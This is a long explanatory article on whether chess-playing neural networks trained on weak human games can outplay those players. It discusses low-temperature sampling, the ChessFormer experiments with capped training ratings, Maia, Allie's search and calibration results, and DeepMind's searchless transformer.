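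The slip does not affect the theorems. Proposition 1 is about the learned distribution itself, before any change of temperature. The proof of Proposition 2 still holds because both formulas give more weight to the most probable answer as the temperature falls, and both end in greedy play. Zhang and colleagues describe temperature 1 in their experiments as the original distribution, which fits the usual formula.

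Under Proposition 3, a model can transcend a single noisy expert, who gives a random answer with probability ρ and the best answer otherwise. With 20 legal moves, one best move and ρ = 0.9, the expert plays the best move 14.5% of the time and each of the others 4.5% of the time. Greedy play always finds the best move, even without a crowd of players to learn from, because one person's careless errors are scattered over many moves.

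Proposition 4 states that a model can transcend several experts who are good at different inputs. Each expert answers perfectly on one part of the input space and at random everywhere else. With ten experts, 20 legal moves and test positions spread evenly over the ten parts, each expert again plays the best move 14.5% of the time. In any position, one expert knows the best move and the other nine choose at random, so the best move gets 14.5% of the mixture and every other move gets 4.5%. Greedy play is therefore right in every position. The test inputs must come from at least two parts, because otherwise one of the experts would already be perfect.

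Zhang and colleagues also describe two experts who each prefer a mistake. Suppose one plays a bad move 60% of the time and the good move 40%, and the other does the same with a different bad move. Greedy play modelled on either expert alone would always be wrong. In the mixture, the good move has 40% and each bad move has 30%, so greedy play is always right. Their term "majority vote" is a little loose here, because the good move would get no votes if each expert voted only for their favourite. The mixture counts all the moves the experts played, including those they play less often.

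In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the vote under conditions close to those the theory assumes. They created a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and had randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2 on ten million short paragraphs from these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable token. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

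### Where chess departs from the theory

Propositions 3 and 4 predict far too much strength if applied literally to chess. If weak players were perfect players who made random mistakes, a model trained on their games would play perfectly by always choosing its most probable move. But the bot maia1 is rated only about 1500. Zhang and colleagues present these cases as simple examples in which transcendence is possible, and they list several simplifying assumptions, all of which chess violates to some degree.

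**Everyone faces the same inputs.** Chess players choose their own openings and tend to reach positions they know. Abreu and colleagues dropped this assumption and found a condition that two experts, a and b, must meet for the mixture to beat them both. Write r_a and r_b for their rewards on an input, and g_a and g_b for the chances that the training answer to that input came from a or from b. To beat a, the mixture needs the average of g_b(r_b − r_a) to be positive, and to beat b it needs the average of g_a(r_a − r_b) to be positive. Adding the two conditions shows that the average of

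(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)

must be positive. Each expert has to supply more of the data where that expert is better.

For example, one player might score 80% in open positions and 40% in closed ones, while another scores the reverse. Both average 60% on an equal mix. If 90% of the moves in each type of position come from the player who is better at it, a model that samples at temperature 1 scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40, or 76%. It beats both players without any vote, so Proposition 1 no longer holds. If 90% of the moves came from the weaker player instead, the model would score 44%. Players who repeat an opening usually know it, so the effect in chess probably favours the model.

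Proposition 1 assumes that each expert is equally likely to supply the answer, but some people on Lichess play thousands of games and others play a handful. This alone doesn't invalidate the proposition, because a weighted average of scores cannot exceed the highest score either. However, a few regulars can supply many of the moves, and then their personal habits cancel out less well.

This argument assumes that the learner has unlimited data and can learn any function. In practice, most chess positions occur only once, so the training data contain just one player's move for each, and the network has to generalize. To show that their model can do this, Zhang and colleagues plotted its internal activations and found that it groups positions by who is winning. This makes it plausible that the model generalizes between positions, but it doesn't show that the model's most probable move is the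 one most players would choose.

A small simulation in *Transcendence* gives more direct support. Five experts sorted points in a 100-dimensional space into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule. For each of 10,000 points, one randomly chosen expert supplied a label, and a simple linear model learned from these labels. When the experts differed enough from one another, the model at low temperature beat the best of them, even though each point had only one label. The true rule was itself linear, which gave the linear model an advantage that a chess network lacks.

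Generalization can also make a chess model weaker than the players it learned from. A network that has not learned to recognize a tactic cannot reproduce the moves of people who saw it, and changing the sampling temperature won't fix that. Maia's networks are small, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported that a much larger version predicted moves only slightly better. The low rating of maia9 and the nearly equal puzzle scores are consistent with such a limit but don't prove it.

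**The theory assumes that each answer earns its own reward.** It averages those rewards over a fixed set of inputs, but a chess result depends on a whole series of moves, and each move changes the positions that follow. Suppose a player must get two decisions right to win a game. One player always gets only the first right and another always gets only the second right, so both always lose. A model trained equally on both and sampled at temperature 1 gets each decision right half the time, so it wins a quarter of its games. A mixture of players can therefore beat all of them over whole games, even though it only matches their average on each decision. It can also do worse than they do, for example by starting one player's plan and continuing with another's.

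**Errors do not coincide.** This condition matters most for the committee, and Abreu and colleagues write that non-experts often share misconceptions. In Proposition 4 with ten experts, suppose that the nine who don't know the best move play one tempting mistake with probability t, and otherwise choose at random. The mistake gets more votes than the best move once 0.9t exceeds 0.1. This means that if the mistake tempts just over one in nine of the uninformed experts, greedy play goes from always right to always wrong.

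The same difficulty comes up outside chess. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a study of learning from demonstrators of mixed skill, says that methods for learning from noisy demonstrations assume that good data dominate. The study treats structured mistakes, which are not random, as a separate problem.

### How often chess players make the same mistake

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, measured how much errors depend on the position. They used endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely, and counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They analyzed 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from tournaments between top players. For each position they computed the blunder potential, the share of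 legal moves that are blunders.

Blunder rates depended more on the position than on the player's rating. Among amateurs, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did in positions with a potential of 0.3.

Players who all find a position hard may still make different mistakes in it. The researchers found that a simple formula described the average blunder rates well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given good move as any given blunder, with c about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves and only one of them keeps the win. With c = 15, amateurs blunder 19/(15 + 19) of the time, or about 56%. But they choose the winning move 44% of the time and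 each blunder only about 3% of the time. If people chose their moves this way, a model trained on amateurs that always played the most probable move would never blunder in these endgames.

Averages over many positions can hide the traps, however. Some endgame positions came up thousands of times, so Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan could compare players of different ratings in exactly the same position. In several of them the blunder rate was about the same at every rating, and in several others stronger players blundered more often. In the examples they show of stronger players blundering more, the player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so a deliberate gamble doesn't explain the blunders. This suggests that improving players learn rules of thumb that fail in these positions. The blunder rate alone doesn't show whether one wrong move was the most popular choice.

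Maia gives a more direct measure because it predicts the specific move. A greedy Maia, which always plays its most probable move, repeats the blatant blunders that it predicts exactly, more than 25% of the total. In the other positions it avoids the player's mistake, though it may make a different one. The 25% figure covers only positions in which the player blundered, so it leaves out those in which the player chose well and Maia's most probable move was a blunder.

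Some shared errors disappear as players improve. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a player made a tempting but wrong pawn move, and the Maia networks predicted that people stop choosing it at a rating of around 1500. A committee of 1200-rated players would vote for that move, however many members it had.

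## The experiment with training games capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500

The main test of the committee argument started from an observation by Zhang and colleagues that maia1, trained on players rated 1100 to 1199, plays at about 1500 on Lichess. That rating doesn't prove that a vote made the bot stronger than its players. To isolate the effect of the vote, they had three new models each play at several temperatures and compared each model's strength at every temperature with that of the best player it learned from. If the vote lifts a model above its players, the model should be stronger than them at low temperatures but not at temperature 1, where Proposition 1 rules this out.

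### Training on capped games

Zhang and colleagues started from about one billion human games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They made three training sets by keeping only games in which both players were rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, then trained one model on each: ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500. (The Chessformer architecture behind Maia-3 is a separate project.) The sets had no minimum rating, so ChessFormer 1500 also learned from players rated 900.

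Each model is a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, with 50 million parameters. Its input is the text of a game in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and it learns to predict the next character from a vocabulary of 32. It receives no picture of the board, no rules and no ratings. To write a legal bishop move, the network has to infer from the preceding text where the bishop is and what blocks it.

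Training was short relative to the amount of data available. The published settings were 100,000 steps of 125,000 characters each, or 12.5 billion characters in total. At about 400 characters per game, that is roughly 30 million games' worth of text. One run took 6 to 12 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

ChessFormer writes moves one character at a time, so at low temperature it sometimes does not play its most probable move. Suppose it gives 35% to the pawn move e4, 25% to the pawn move d4, and 22% and 18% to the knight moves Nf3 and Nc3. The most probable move is e4, but the most probable first character is "N", with 40% against 35% for "e". A model that picks the most probable character at each step writes "N" and then completes the likelier knight move, Nf3, which has only 22%. This does not happen with Allie, which treats each move as one token.

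### Measuring the models' strength

Zhang and colleagues rated the models in two stages. They first had Stockfish, at three of its weakened levels and with a tenth of a second per move, play several hundred games on Lichess against maia1, maia5 and maia9. Stockfish's ratings were 1552 at level 1, 1842 at level 3 and 2142 at level 5. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and they calculated its Glicko-2 rating from the 300 results.

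Both stages contribute error to the final ratings. By the Elo formula, a model rated 1450 should score about 36 points in 100 games against level 1, 9 or 10 against level 3, and 2 against level 5. Games that one side nearly always wins give little information about the exact rating gap, so most of the information comes from the 100 games against level 1. The standard error from 300 such games is about 30 rating points. The ratings of the Stockfish levels are uncertain by 45 to 59 points, and an error in them shifts the ratings of all three ChessFormers in the same direction. The Maia bots are also a slightly imprecise reference, since maia1's blitz and rapid ratings were about 80 points apart in May 2024.

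An error of 100 points is therefore possible. That would matter for a model rated near its cap, but it could not explain a lead of several hundred points over the cap.

### Strength at low temperature

The models played at temperatures from 0.001, where play is almost deterministic, to 1.5, where unlikely moves are more common. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 and ChessFormer 1300 about 1500. Both exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature, and Zhang and colleagues describe its rating as similar to that of the players it learned from.

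A player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000, so ChessFormer 1000 is far stronger than the best players in its training games. Some of those players were surely better than their ratings, but not by 450 points. ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200 points, which corresponds to a score of 76%, is less certain but still larger than the likely error.

Comparing a model with its cap is a demanding test, because most of the players it trained on were rated below the cap. Lichess ratings in 2020 roughly fit a bell curve, which gives average ratings of about 850 for players below 1000, 1100 for those below 1300, and 1230 for those below 1500. These are estimates for players, and the averages over games may differ.

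| Model | Estimated average training player | Rating at temperature 0.001 | Lead over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | about 850 | about 1450 | about 450 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | about 1100 | about 1500 | about 200 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | about 1230 | did not exceed 1500 | none |

If ChessFormer 1500 came close to a 1500 rating, it was still well above its typical training player. It failed only the strictest of the three standards, which is to beat the best player in the training set.

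### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a low temperature improves play a little in most positions or a lot in a few. They had ChessFormer 1000 play 100 games at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For every move it made, they also drew 100 moves that the same model would have made in that position at temperature 1. Stockfish then estimated the winning chances after each move. The difference between the low-temperature move and the average of the 100 alternatives is what they call the favor:

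F(f′, f; x) = E[r(x, y) for y from f′] − E[r(x, y) for y from f]

Here x is a position from the low-temperature games, r(x, y) is the chance of winning after move y, f′ is the model at low temperature and f is the model at temperature 1. If the low-temperature move gives a 60% chance of winning and the alternatives average 52%, the favor is 8 percentage points.

| Temperature | Average winning chances | Average favor | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top five |
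|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 0.99 points | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 2.15 points | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain at temperature 0.001 was 2.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 either way, and in some positions the gain was above 5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from a small share of positions. This is plausible, because avoiding one 50-point mistake every 23 moves would be enough to produce an average gain of about 2.15 points. In one of their examples, White has pinned a black rook, so every move except one rook move loses heavily, and the model's probability concentrates on that move as the temperature falls. The examples are hand-picked, however, and no experiment tested whether the large gains alone would have lifted the model above the rating cap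 on its training games.

The measure is based on the performance difference lemma, a result in reinforcement learning. If r were the model's expected score after making move y and then continuing at temperature 1, the favors of all the moves in a game would add up, on average, to the exact difference in score between the two ways of playing. But r is Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances, which assumes accurate play, while in games at this level both sides often give an advantage back. ChessFormer 1000 made 38.2 moves per game, and 38.2 times 2.15 is 82 percentage points. A low temperature can't have added that much, because a model rated 1450 scores only about 36% against level 1 in total. The favor is good evidence that low-temperature moves are better, but it can't be converted into rating points.

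Even at temperature 0.001, a third of the model's moves were outside Stockfish's top five. Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as the removal of errors, and they write that it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Illegal moves

ChessFormer can output any string of characters, including illegal moves and nonsense. It lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. A lower temperature might therefore have raised its rating partly by reducing illegal moves, which would not reflect better chess judgment.

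The published paper does not answer this question. The appendices in the conference version by Zhang and colleagues contain proofs, example positions and training settings, but no rates of illegal moves at any temperature.

The five-attempt rule probably put low temperatures at a disadvantage, however. Suppose the model gives 60% of its probability to an illegal move. At temperature 1 it fails five times in a row, and loses, with a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. At temperature 0.001 it writes the same illegal move five times and loses. If the illegal move has only 40% and a legal move has more, the model loses about 1% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0.001. The low temperature therefore raises the chance of losing by about 92 percentage points in the first position and lowers it by about 1 point in the second.

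Similar models also rarely make illegal moves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained the text model whose code Zhang and colleagues adapted, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. If 0.2% of a model's most probable moves were illegal, it would lose about 7% of its 38-move games at temperature 0.001 for that reason alone. So illegal moves may well have lowered the reported ratings at low temperature. They are a more likely explanation for the weak play at temperature 1.5, where the model often picks improbable characters.

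### Voting on positions that occur once

To explain the vote, Zhang and colleagues imagine Ben, who has never played chess, facing an opponent rated 1400 in an auditorium full of players rated 1000. Before each of Ben's moves, they all shout advice, and he plays the loudest suggestion. Each of them would blunder several times in a game, but seldom at the same time as most of the others.

The training games rarely show many players choosing a move in the same position. If players chose evenly among just three moves at every turn, there would be about 3.5 billion different games after 20 ply, more than the billion in the data. Real players have favourite openings, so their games stay identical for longer, but by about move 15 nearly every position in the archive is unique. Karvonen looked at 100 games that a text model had played, and by the tenth turn none of them matched a game in its training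 data. In a unique position, the most popular move on record is whatever the one player who reached it chose, even if it was a blunder.

The model must therefore combine players' choices from different positions that it treats as alike. Suppose that in a thousand games, each with a different position, a pawn attacks the opponent's queen, and 70% of the players move the queen to safety while 30% overlook the threat. A network that recognizes the attack but cannot predict which players will overlook it minimizes its loss by giving about 70% probability to the moves that save the queen. At low temperature, it then saves the queen in nearly every such position, including ones that have never been played.

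This works only as well as the network distinguishes between different kinds of positions. If it cannot detect an attack by a distant bishop, it groups those positions with quiet ones and predicts a quiet move, even though many of the players saw the threat. A low temperature then makes it choose that move more often. Zhang and colleagues' plot of the network's activations shows positions grouped by who is winning, but a vote on a particular move requires much finer groups.

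*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports that large transformers trained on Stockfish's judgments predicted the value of moves on new boards quite accurately. The best of them reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess without any search. A transformer can therefore, in principle, play well in positions it has never seen, but these networks learned from a strong engine's evaluations rather than from one weak player's choice in each position.

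The second, less encouraging result comes from Abreu and colleagues, who tested questions that no simulated expert could answer, because each required joining two facts known to different experts. A language model with about a billion parameters had learned nearly all the single facts, but it answered only 34% of the joined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varied phrasing raised the figure to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. Chess positions seldom divide so neatly into what two players know, but the test shows that a model can learn every part of an answer and still get it wrong.

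### Why ChessFormer 1500 did not pass its cap

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its training games. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. If so, the vote would have less noise to remove as the cap rises.

To test this, they measured how much players disagree, using the normalized entropy of the moves in a position:

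H = −Σ f(m) log₂ f(m) / log₂ n

where f(m) is the share of players who chose move m, and n is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players spread evenly over all legal moves. For 20 legal moves and a split of 50%, 30% and 20%, it is about 0.34. They drew a million games from each training set and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left 2,681 positions for the cap of 1000, 3,037 for 1300 and 3,169 for 1500. The average entropy fell with each step up in the cap, as they expected.

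The measurement supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation only weakly. It covers only positions that recur more than 100 times in a million games, which, as they acknowledge, come from the opening, the start of the middlegame and the endgame. In the opening, weak players' disagreement is often harmless because several moves are about equally good, and most decisive blunders come later.

Entropy also doesn't distinguish scattered mistakes from shared ones. In the position from the previous section, four good moves get 15% each and one trap gets 40%. With 20 legal moves, the entropy is 0.50, and greedy play chooses the trap. If instead 90% of players find the best move and the rest spread over ten others, the entropy is only 0.19, and greedy play chooses the best move. Better players agree more often partly because they more often find the same good move, so one would expect entropy to fall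 as skill rises, whether or not the remaining mistakes are shared.

Maia5 also poses a problem for the explanation. It learned from players rated 1500 to 1599, a narrower group whose average is about 300 points above the estimate for ChessFormer 1500's players, and its rapid rating in June 2024 was 1662. If players near 1500 disagreed too little for a vote to help, maia5 should not have passed the top of its band either. But it did so by only about 60 points, and it learned from games without time scrambles, so this is weak evidence.

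Another possible explanation is that a text model of this size and training cannot play much better than 1500, whatever games it learns from. That would explain why all three ChessFormers ended up at about 1500 or a little below, although the caps on their training games ranged from 1000 to 1500. This explanation is an inference from other models, not a finding of Zhang and colleagues.

Karvonen's model comes close to a direct test. It has the same 16 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and width of 512 as the ChessFormers, and it learned from 16 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1,690. It scored 64% against Stockfish level 0, which Karvonen put at about 1300, so its rating was about 1400, below the level of its training games, as Karvonen notes. Zhang and colleagues use a different scale, and put the stronger level 1 at 1552 on Lichess. Even if level 0 were as strong as level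 1, 64% would place Karvonen's model at about 1650. It scored 69.6% in a second test of 5,000 games, which raises this upper bound to about 1700. So the model at best matched the average player in its data, and probably fell well short.

Karvonen also trained for longer, using 600,000 steps and about 61 billion characters, five times as much text as each ChessFormer was trained on. The ChessFormers' settings also suggest that their training was unfinished. Zhang and colleagues planned to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, over 400,000 steps. They stopped after 100,000, when it had fallen only from 0.0003 to about 0.00026. Networks usually improve as the rate falls further.

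In a student project, *Chessformer: A Chess-Playing Transformer Model*, Malmborg and Östlund (2025) tried to replicate Karvonen's work with a network of 51 million parameters that reads whole moves instead of characters. It shares only its name with the other Chessformers. Its training games had an average rating of 1650, but it played at an even lower level than the previous model, scoring 36% against Stockfish level 0, for a rating of about 1200.

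Malmborg and Östlund's analysis of 100 games shows that a model can play better than people on most moves and still lose. The model's median move lost 11 centipawns, compared with 16 for the people in its training data. But 14% of its moves lost 150 centipawns or more, against 11% for the people. Malmborg and Östlund attribute the model's weak results to these occasional disastrous blunders, which they regard as a failure to generalize. One would also expect this pattern from a vote by a network that sometimes groups the wrong positions together. The vote improves the typical move, but the wrong groupings add blunders that the training players would not have made.

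A higher cap was also harder to beat because it was further above the average player in the training set. By the bell-curve estimate, the best players were about 150 points above average in the 1000 set and about 270 points above average in the 1500 set. A vote that added the same number of points to the average player in each set would therefore be more likely to pass the lower cap. This would explain some of the pattern even if players' errors overlapped in the same way in every set. It would not explain all of it, because ChessFormer 1000 gained about 600 points over its estimated average and ChessFormer 1500 gained at most about 270.

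Training a larger network for longer on the same capped games could separate these explanations. If it passed 1500, the games must have contained enough disagreement. If it still stopped at the cap, but the same network reached a much higher rating when trained on stronger players' games, the data would be the limit. The network's limit seems the more likely cause, given how weakly similar models played after learning from stronger games, but the three explanations are compatible and each may account for part of the result.

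### Later work

Nobody appears to have replicated the capped-rating experiment in chess, or run a larger version of it, in 2025 or 2026. The result rests on three models, one for each cap. Abreu and colleagues, including Edwin Zhang, used simulated experts instead of chess players. The original paper also reports tests of low temperatures on language models answering reading questions, but without capping skill.

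The closest later work in chess is ChessMimic, which has a separate network for players rated below 1000. Johnson reports that this network matched 51.1% of their moves, but gives no rating from games against opponents of known strength. Even with a rating, the network would not be a clean test of whether a model can outplay the weak players it learned from. It started as a copy of the network for players rated 1800 to 1900, so any skill above 1000 might come from those players' games rather than from combining the moves of many weak players.

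## Rating-conditioned models against human opponents, and what search adds

Allie, the rating-conditioned model that treats a game as a text of moves, played people, whereas the ChessFormers played weakened versions of Stockfish. Allie's developers, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from Edwin Zhang's), put five programs on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against them over several weeks, about three games each.

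### Five programs and a measure of calibration

Four of the programs use the same Allie network and differ only in how they choose moves. The sampling version sets its rating condition to the opponent's rating and samples moves at temperature 1. The greedy version sets the condition to 2500 against everyone and always plays the most probable move. Two more versions add search to the sampling version, one with a fixed amount per move and the other with a varying amount. The fifth program uses whichever of the nine original Maia networks is closest to the opponent's rating.

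A program that matches every opponent's strength should score 50% at every level. To measure how far each program was from this, Zhang and colleagues sorted the opponents into groups 200 rating points wide. They defined the skill calibration error for a group B as

SCE(B) = |performance rating against B − average rating of the players in B|

A performance rating is the opponents' average rating plus a difference that depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues took the difference from a table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023), where a score of 50% gives 0 and 75% gives 193. A program that scores 75% against players averaging 1100 performs at 1293 and has a calibration error of 193.

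| Program | Performance against the 1100 group | Performance against the 2500 group | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 1251 | 2138 | 146 | 336 |
| Allie, sampling at temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 | 127 | 351 |
| Allie, greedy, condition 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 | 677 |
| Allie, fixed search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 | 166 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 | 95 |

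Performance ratings become unreliable when one side wins nearly every game. In FIDE's table, a score of 98% corresponds to a rating difference of 589, and 99% to 677. For a perfect score, FIDE calls the difference indeterminate and enters 800 as a notional value. The greedy version's largest error, 677, matches the entry for 99%, so its 1799 probably comes from a 99% score against players averaging about 1122. In that case, one more loss in every hundred games would have lowered it to 1711.

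This also explains most of the gap between one program's performance ratings of 1799 against weak players and 2260 against strong ones. A program rated 2260 should lose only about one game in 700 to players rated 1122. If rare late blunders make it lose one in 100, its performance rating drops by hundreds of points, so 1799 is a poor estimate of its strength.

The figures for the strongest opponents are steadier. The sampling version scored 11.1% against players above 2400, and FIDE's table converts 11% into a rating difference of −351. A score of 9% or 13% would have changed the result by only about 30 points. With five programs and eight groups, each of the 40 combinations would have about 190 games if the games were evenly spread. An even match of that length has a standard error of about 25 points. Chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated program a mean error of about 20 points,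 so the adaptive version's 49 is close to the best this test could show.

### Sampling reproduces weak players but not strong ones

Against the weakest group, the sampling version performed at 1134, which is within the error of a perfect match. This is expected in theory, since a model that samples at temperature 1 makes each mistake about as often as the players do. Allie also learned from whole games, including moves made in time scrambles. The Maia networks did not, which may be one reason Maia performed about 120 points higher against the same group. Another may be that the lowest Maia network learned from players rated 1100 to 1199, while the group's ratings started at 1000.

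The study does not show how much greedy play alone would add against weak players. The greedy version was conditioned on a rating of 2500, so its lead over the sampling version in those games reflects both a higher rating condition and a lower temperature. In the strongest group, where the two versions had nearly the same condition, greedy play gained 124 points. Greedy play still removed some mistakes at that level, but this version lost 75% of its games against players above 2400.

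The programs without search fell further behind as their opponents got stronger. Maia and the sampling version were roughly level with players rated below 2100, but against players rated above 2400, every program without search performed at least 200 points below its opponents. From the weakest group of opponents to the strongest, the opponents' ratings rose by nearly 1,400 points and the sampling version's performance rose by 1,000.

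One opponent, rated 2038, wrote that the sampling version lost a piece out of nowhere, without having missed a tactic. Sampling occasionally causes such accidents because even a small chance of a blunder on each move adds up over a whole game. Several players also complained of blunders late in the game.

### Search with a value learned from human results

Allie's network has a second output, the value estimate, which predicts the result of the game. In training, the target is 1 if White won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black won, and the loss is the squared difference between target and prediction. Predicting the average result minimizes the average loss. If White wins 60% of games from similar positions, draws 10% and loses 30%, the ideal estimate is 0.6 − 0.3, or 0.3.

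Although no engine evaluated any of these positions, Allie's estimates predicted game results about as well as Stockfish did after examining a million positions per move, and sometimes better. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because Allie receives the players' ratings and Stockfish does not.

Game results contain information that the moves alone do not. If 55% of players choose a tempting mistake, a network trained to predict moves learns to give it a 55% probability. Those players lose more often afterwards, and a value estimate trained on results reflects those losses. Weak players' games can therefore show that a popular move is bad even if most of the players never realized it.

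Allie uses the value estimate in Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Here P(a) is the probability the network gives move a, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves, and Q(a) is the average value found after it. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well, and the right-hand term favours moves that people often play and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

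Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as a compromise. The search approximates the move probabilities π that maximize

Σ Q(a) π(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ P)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets how strongly the program holds to human moves. The solution gives each move a probability proportional to P(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ). Take the trap from the earlier example, which 55% of players fall into and 45% avoid. Suppose the search finds that the trap is worth 0.2 less than the good move, and λ is 0.1. The good move's probability then rises from 45% to about 86%. A lower temperature could not have done this, because it only strengthens whichever move is already on top.

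The adaptive version sets the number of simulations for each move by multiplying Allie's prediction of how long a person would think by a constant, chosen so that the average is 50 simulations per move. If the constant were 20 per second, a recapture predicted to take half a second would get 10 simulations, and a decision predicted to take eight seconds would get 160. Zhang and colleagues kept λ the same for all moves, so extra simulations improve the value estimates without reducing the weight given to human moves.

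Against the strongest group, the fixed search, also with 50 simulations per move, performed at 2318. The adaptive search performed at 2528, which is 392 points above the sampling version, but both kinds of search raised move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Near the bottom of the rating scale, the adaptive search added only 62 points. This may be because the value estimate depends on the players' ratings. A lost piece often does not decide a game between two beginners, so the search would find smaller differences between moves and override the human move probabilities less often.

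The adaptive version of Allie relies only on human games and a modest amount of computation, so the network had learned enough to support much stronger play than sampling produced. Allie still did not surpass the players it learned from. It reached roughly the level of the people it was set to copy, and its training data included players rated well above 2500.

### Why imitation without search falls short

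Random slips explain part of the shortfall. Greedy play, which removes them, recovered 124 of the 351 points, or about a third.

Strong players' games are also scarce. A rating of 2500 puts a player in the top 0.4% on Lichess. Zhang and colleagues balanced their data so that each 100-point rating group supplied roughly the same number of games, but their results suggest that more games would help more than a bigger network. Halving the data lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by 0.3.

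A scarcity of games cannot fully explain the shortfall, because the shortfall also appears at levels where games are plentiful. The Maia network for 1900-rated players learned from 12 million games, but *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that it plays hundreds of rating points below those players.

A third possible cause is that the model's own mistakes lead to positions that strong players rarely reach, where it has few good examples to draw on. Networks get worse in unfamiliar positions. Allie's most probable move was legal in practically every position from human games, but in only 96.6% of positions with the king in check from randomly generated games. A small DeepMind network rated 2054 against other programs was rated only 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start.

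The remaining explanation is that strong players calculate several moves ahead, while a network that picks a move without search can only approximate the result. This explanation has better evidence than the others. Jacob and colleagues noted that the Maia network for 1900-rated players plays at their level only in bullet games, where there is little time to calculate. They then added a 50-simulation search to three Maia networks, using the networks' own value estimates, and varied the constant c, which controls how closely the search follows human moves.

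| Maia network | Accuracy without search | Best accuracy with search | Accuracy with the loosest tie to human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Search improved predictions most for the strongest players, whose moves were also predicted best when search could depart further from the network's original probabilities. With some settings, the program with search won over 90% of its games against the same network without it, and also predicted human moves better. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues had found that search made predictions worse. The settings may explain the difference, since Jacob and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when search could depart too far from the network's probabilities.

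The success of search does not fully settle which explanation is right, because looking ahead would also correct errors caused by scarce data or unfamiliar positions. But calculation best explains why the gap grows with the players' strength and shrinks when they have no time to think.

### Networks that learned from an engine

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, is the main evidence that a network can play strong chess without searching ahead during the game. The researchers took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion evaluations. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without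 examining the opponent's replies.

The network's blitz rating on Lichess was 2895 after 174 games against people. The greedy version of Allie, which has more parameters, had a performance rating of 2260 against its strongest human opponents. Site ratings and performance ratings are slightly different measures, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of over 600 points.

The network rated 2895 against people on Lichess was rated only 2299 against other programs there. The DeepMind researchers suggest that the two pools of players may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical blunders more severely than people do. The program also consulted Stockfish when all of its top five moves looked completely winning, because it sometimes failed to win such games on its own. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster"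 for such networks, noting that online ratings run well above those from tournament play and that none of these networks has been tested in slow games. The same caution applies to Allie's rating of 2528.

The network was also weaker than its teacher. In a tournament between programs, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2711, about 410 points above the network's 2299. Allie's sampling version trailed its strongest opponents by a similar margin, although the rating scales differ. Both networks played without search and came out a few hundred points below teachers that calculate. DeepMind's network may be much stronger than Allie mainly because it had a stronger teacher.

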